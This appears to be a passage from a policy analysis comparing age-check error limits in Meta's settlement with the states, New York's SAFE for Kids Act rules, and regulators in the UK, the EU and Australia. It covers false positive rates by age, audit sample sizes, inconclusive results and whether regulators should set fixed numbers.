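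Separate age bands also allow a stricter limit for younger teenagers, who are easier for software to tell from adults. The NYC Health Department (2025) gave this reason for supporting limits by age in New York's rules.

But a single rate for an age band still doesn't show how the rate differs between the ages within it. At a challenge age of 25, roc-000 admits 6.3% of 16-year-olds and 10.3% of 17-year-olds in NIST's Application photographs. With equal numbers of each age, the combined rate is 8.3%, which is within the settlement's limit even though the rate at 17 is above 10%.

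The limits also apply to each band as a whole, not to each sex or ethnic group. At a challenge age of 25, Innovatrics-001 admits 4.8% of 17-year-olds on average, which would easily meet a 10% limit, but it admits 22% of the girls born in West Africa. In response to New York's draft, the NYC Health Department asked the state to deal with methods that meet a limit overall but far exceed it for one group.

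### Testing, cheating and second chances

According to EFF, every method must be tested each year. The California Attorney General says an independent auditor will have wide access to Meta's information, report regularly and be able to take concerns to the states.

The number of minors tested will affect how reliable the results are. Suppose a check actually admits 12% of 16- and 17-year-olds. If the auditor tests 100 of them, there is about a one-in-three chance that 10% or fewer pass and the check appears to meet the limit. With 1,000, the chance is about 3%. A stricter auditor could require 95% confidence that the true rate is below 10%. A company whose true rate is 8% would then need a test of about 1,300 minors to have an 80% chance of meeting that requirement.

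If Meta breaks the agreement, the states can sue. A state can sue without delay if it believes a threat to public health or safety requires immediate action, which suggests that it must otherwise take some steps first.

The limits exclude "method circumvention", so a 15-year-old who persuades an older cousin to take the selfie presumably doesn't count. The agreement deals with cheating separately, by requiring Meta to restrict the number of attempts and monitor the accounts of people who have passed as adults. If someone's behaviour suggests that they are a minor who cheated, Meta must ask for another check, and a user who refuses gets a teenager's account. New users who have not taken a check within 14 days also get a teenager's account, whatever age they claim to be.

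The limits apply to each method, but a minor who fails one may be able to try another. If two methods each wrongly pass 10% of 17-year-olds and their errors are independent, 19% will pass at least one. With three methods, 27% will. In practice the errors probably overlap, so the rate for two methods would be between 10% and 19%.

*As Age Assurance Moves Into Practice*, by KGI, a technology policy institute at Georgetown University, makes this criticism of New York's rules, which also set limits for individual methods. It recommends also testing the whole process that users go through. Meta's auditor could do this by following a group of 17-year-olds through every check and appeal open to them and counting how many end up with adult accounts.

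### New York's limits for each age

New York's rules implement the 2024 Stop Addictive Feeds Exploitation (SAFE) for Kids Act. The state's attorney general released the final rules on July 28, 2026, and they take effect on January 25, 2027. According to ZwillGen's *New York's Final Rules for Kids Set a New Benchmark* (2026), a law firm's summary, they cover platforms on which personalised feeds take up at least 20% of active users' time. These platforms may show such feeds only to adults and to minors whose parents consent. Other minors can still use the platforms and see, for example, posts from accounts they follow.

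The table compares New York's maximum FPRs, as Biometric Update reports them, with the settlement's limits for commercial methods.

| Age | New York | Meta settlement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 13 | 1% (ages 8–13 together) | 3% (ages 13–15 together) |
| 14–15 | 2% | 3% (ages 13–15 together) |
| 16 | 8% | 10% (ages 16–17 together) |
| 17 | 15% | 10% (ages 16–17 together) |

For children aged 7 and under, New York's limit is 0.1%.

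IAPP's *A view from DC*, a commentary from an association of privacy professionals, finds the settlement usually a little stronger than state laws. On error rates, neither set of limits is stricter at every age. In a test with equal numbers of 16- and 17-year-olds, software that just met New York's limits would have an average error rate of 11.5% and break the settlement's limit. Software that admitted 3% of the 16-year-olds and 17% of the 17-year-olds would meet the settlement's limit but break New York's.

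For real software, the limit for younger teenagers may be the harder one to meet. At a challenge age of 25, roc-000 admits 2.0% of 14-year-olds and 3.7% of 15-year-olds in NIST's Application photographs. The average of 2.85% meets the settlement's limit, and adding 13-year-olds would probably lower the average. But 2.85% is above New York's limit of 2% for ages 14 and 15. Roc-001 would meet both sets of limits on these photographs, admitting an average of about 1% at ages 14 and 15, 3.1% at 16 and 6.8% at 17.

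An accredited outside body must certify each method every year, and platforms must keep the results for at least ten years. Inside Privacy's *New York Publishes Final SAFE for Kids Act Rules* (2026) lists false positives, false negatives and inconclusive results among the things the tests must cover. According to the Age Check Certification Scheme's *Implementation of the New York SAFE for Kids Act* (2026), a notice based on the proposed rules, a method must meet New York's error limits as well as ISO/IEC 27566, IEEE 2089.1 or an equivalent standard. Companies that already hold a certificate can extend it to cover the New York requirements. A New York certificate will therefore guarantee a maximum error rate at age 17, which certification to ISO/IEC 27566 alone does not.

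### Inconclusive results

New York leaves inconclusive results out of the FPR. This matters because not everyone with such a result has to complete another check. KGI explains that a platform may presume someone is an adult if every method it offers gives an inconclusive result and it has no other knowledge that the person is a minor.

Suppose 1,000 people aged 17 take the only check a platform offers. The result is inconclusive for 200 of them, and the software judges 80 of the other 800 to be adults. The official FPR is 80 out of 800, or 10%, which is well within the limit. If the platform then treats the 200 as adults, 280 of the 1,000 get the personalised feed.

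If a platform treats an estimate between 18 and the challenge age as inconclusive and has no second method, the presumption could let in the people the buffer is meant to stop. Certifiers must report how often results are inconclusive, so the attorney general should be able to spot a method with an unusually high rate.

New York also requires that methods detect at least 98% of attempts to circumvent them. KGI objects that such a percentage depends on which tricks the tester uses. A tester who tried 98 printed photographs and two convincing deepfakes could report a 98% detection rate even if both deepfakes worked. KGI would prefer certifiers to assess whether a platform has taken appropriate steps against the most common tricks.

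### Neither rule limits errors about adults

Software that judged everyone to be a minor would meet every limit in the settlement and in New York's rules. No platform would want to use it, since adults would be angry, but a platform might accept a fairly high false negative rate (FNR), the share of adults judged to be minors, to keep its FPR down. EFF criticises the settlement for not limiting the FNR, and KGI makes the same criticism of New York's rules.

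An adult whom Meta mistakes for a teenager gets the two-hour limit and the overnight block. The settlement gives that adult a right to appeal, and Meta must make a timely decision and explain it. Adults without identity documents also get some protection, because users won't have to submit government identification, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's *AG Campbell Reaches Landmark Settlement with Meta*. New York also has an appeal process, and it generally requires platforms that check government identification to offer an alternative.

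KGI wants future rules to limit both errors. The limit for adults would have to cover the whole process, including any further check, because a face check with a large buffer stops nearly all 18-year-olds by design. That may be acceptable if most of them can then prove their age in a minute. A regulator would want to know how many adults still have a teenager's account at the end of the process.

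### Regulators that set no maximum

Ofcom requires "highly effective" age checks for pornography. Its 2025 guidance lists methods that can meet this standard, including facial age estimation, matching a face to an identity document, and credit card checks. Ofcom expects these methods to be technically accurate, robust, reliable and fair. The guidance recommends a challenge age but sets no maximum for the MAE or for either error rate.

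*Explaining facial age estimation* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Ofcom's guidance also describes confidence intervals. For example, an estimate of 25 with a margin of two years places someone between 23 and 27. The margin is useful only if the company also reports how often the true age falls outside it, and even then it is not a false positive rate.

When Ofcom issued the guidance, it said numerical limits might be useful later, once testing methods, industry standards and independent research had developed further. Biometric Update reports that Ofcom now has to refine its definition of "highly effective". Pornography sites must keep a written record of the age checks they use and publish a summary.

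The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on how online platforms should protect minors under the EU's Digital Services Act list accuracy, reliability, robustness, intrusiveness and effect on discrimination as criteria for judging age checks. They don't set a maximum MAE, a minimum buffer or a maximum error rate. For pornography and gambling, the Commission recommends verifying age, for example from an identity document. It considers estimation better suited to services with lower risks. Before adopting any age check, a platform should assess whether it is appropriate and proportionate.

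In Australia, social media companies must take "reasonable steps" to prevent people under 16 from having accounts. Guidance from the eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, does not require a particular MAE, buffer or error rate. A company can't rely only on the age users declare, and it must be able to show the regulator what steps it took.

A limit like Meta's would be hard to meet for a minimum age of 16. In the Australian trial, six companies' systems together passed 73% of 15-year-olds, apparently with no buffer. To bring that below 10%, a company would need a large buffer or another kind of check, and many 16- and 17-year-olds would then have to prove their age another way. Few of them have a driving licence or a credit card. According to Rijo, Ofcom has noted that current methods separate adults from minors reasonably well, but that far fewer can tell a 14-year-old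 from a 16-year-old.

### Should regulators set a number?

A fixed limit is easier to enforce than a general standard, under which the regulator and the company may disagree about what counts as "highly effective" or "reasonable". If a test shows that a method admits 20% of 17-year-olds, the method breaks New York's rule, and the company can't argue that 20% is good enough. A limit also gives developers a target they can test against before launching a product. PBS's *With time limits and stronger age checks, Meta's new rules for kids* quotes a description of the settlement's age section as "reasonably good because it has measurement".

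The age-check industry likes New York's approach too. Biometric Update's *New York's proposed age assurance rules 'clearest and smartest' to emerge* describes minimum performance levels as what UK legislation is missing. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, points out that the firms and bodies praising the rules profit from the services the rules require. That is a good reason to discount their praise, but KGI and the NYC Health Department, which don't sell age checks, also support measurable limits. NetChoice's more serious objection is that annual testing will cost smaller platforms the most, though a small platform could reduce the cost by using a supplier's certified method instead of developing its own.

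Others prefer flexible rules. The Family Online Safety Institute (FOSI, 2025) urged New York to take a risk-based approach with several ways to comply, in line with emerging rules in the UK, Australia and France. The risk depends on the service. A 17-year-old who wrongly passes New York's check gets a personalised feed on a platform they could use anyway, so an error rate of 15% may be tolerable there. A regulator can set different limits for different services, but it has to decide on each one, whereas a general standard can cover a new service immediately.

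Age-check technology also changes faster than the rules. In NIST's tests, the lowest FPR for 17-year-olds at a challenge age of 25 fell from 4.7% in May 2024 to 1.7% in May 2026, assuming both figures refer to the same age group. New York's 15% limit is almost nine times the newer rate.

Under a fixed limit, better software may not reduce the number of minors who get through. A company whose software admits 2% of 17-year-olds at a challenge age of 25 can lower the challenge age until the rate reaches the limit. Fewer adults would then face a further check, but about as many minors would pass as with worse software and a higher challenge age. A flexible standard lets the regulator expect more as software improves, but only if the regulator knows what rates companies are achieving.

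Regular reviews could keep fixed limits up to date. The limits on Meta's own methods tighten after the first year, but the clause has no further reductions after the second year, and Meta's obligations last for ten years. New York's annual tests will produce the evidence needed for a review, but the rules don't require anyone to publish the results. The NYC Health Department had asked for at least the main figures to be public. A regulator in London or Sydney could learn from a certificate that a product admits at most 15% of 17-year-olds, but not whether the measured rate was 14% or 2%.
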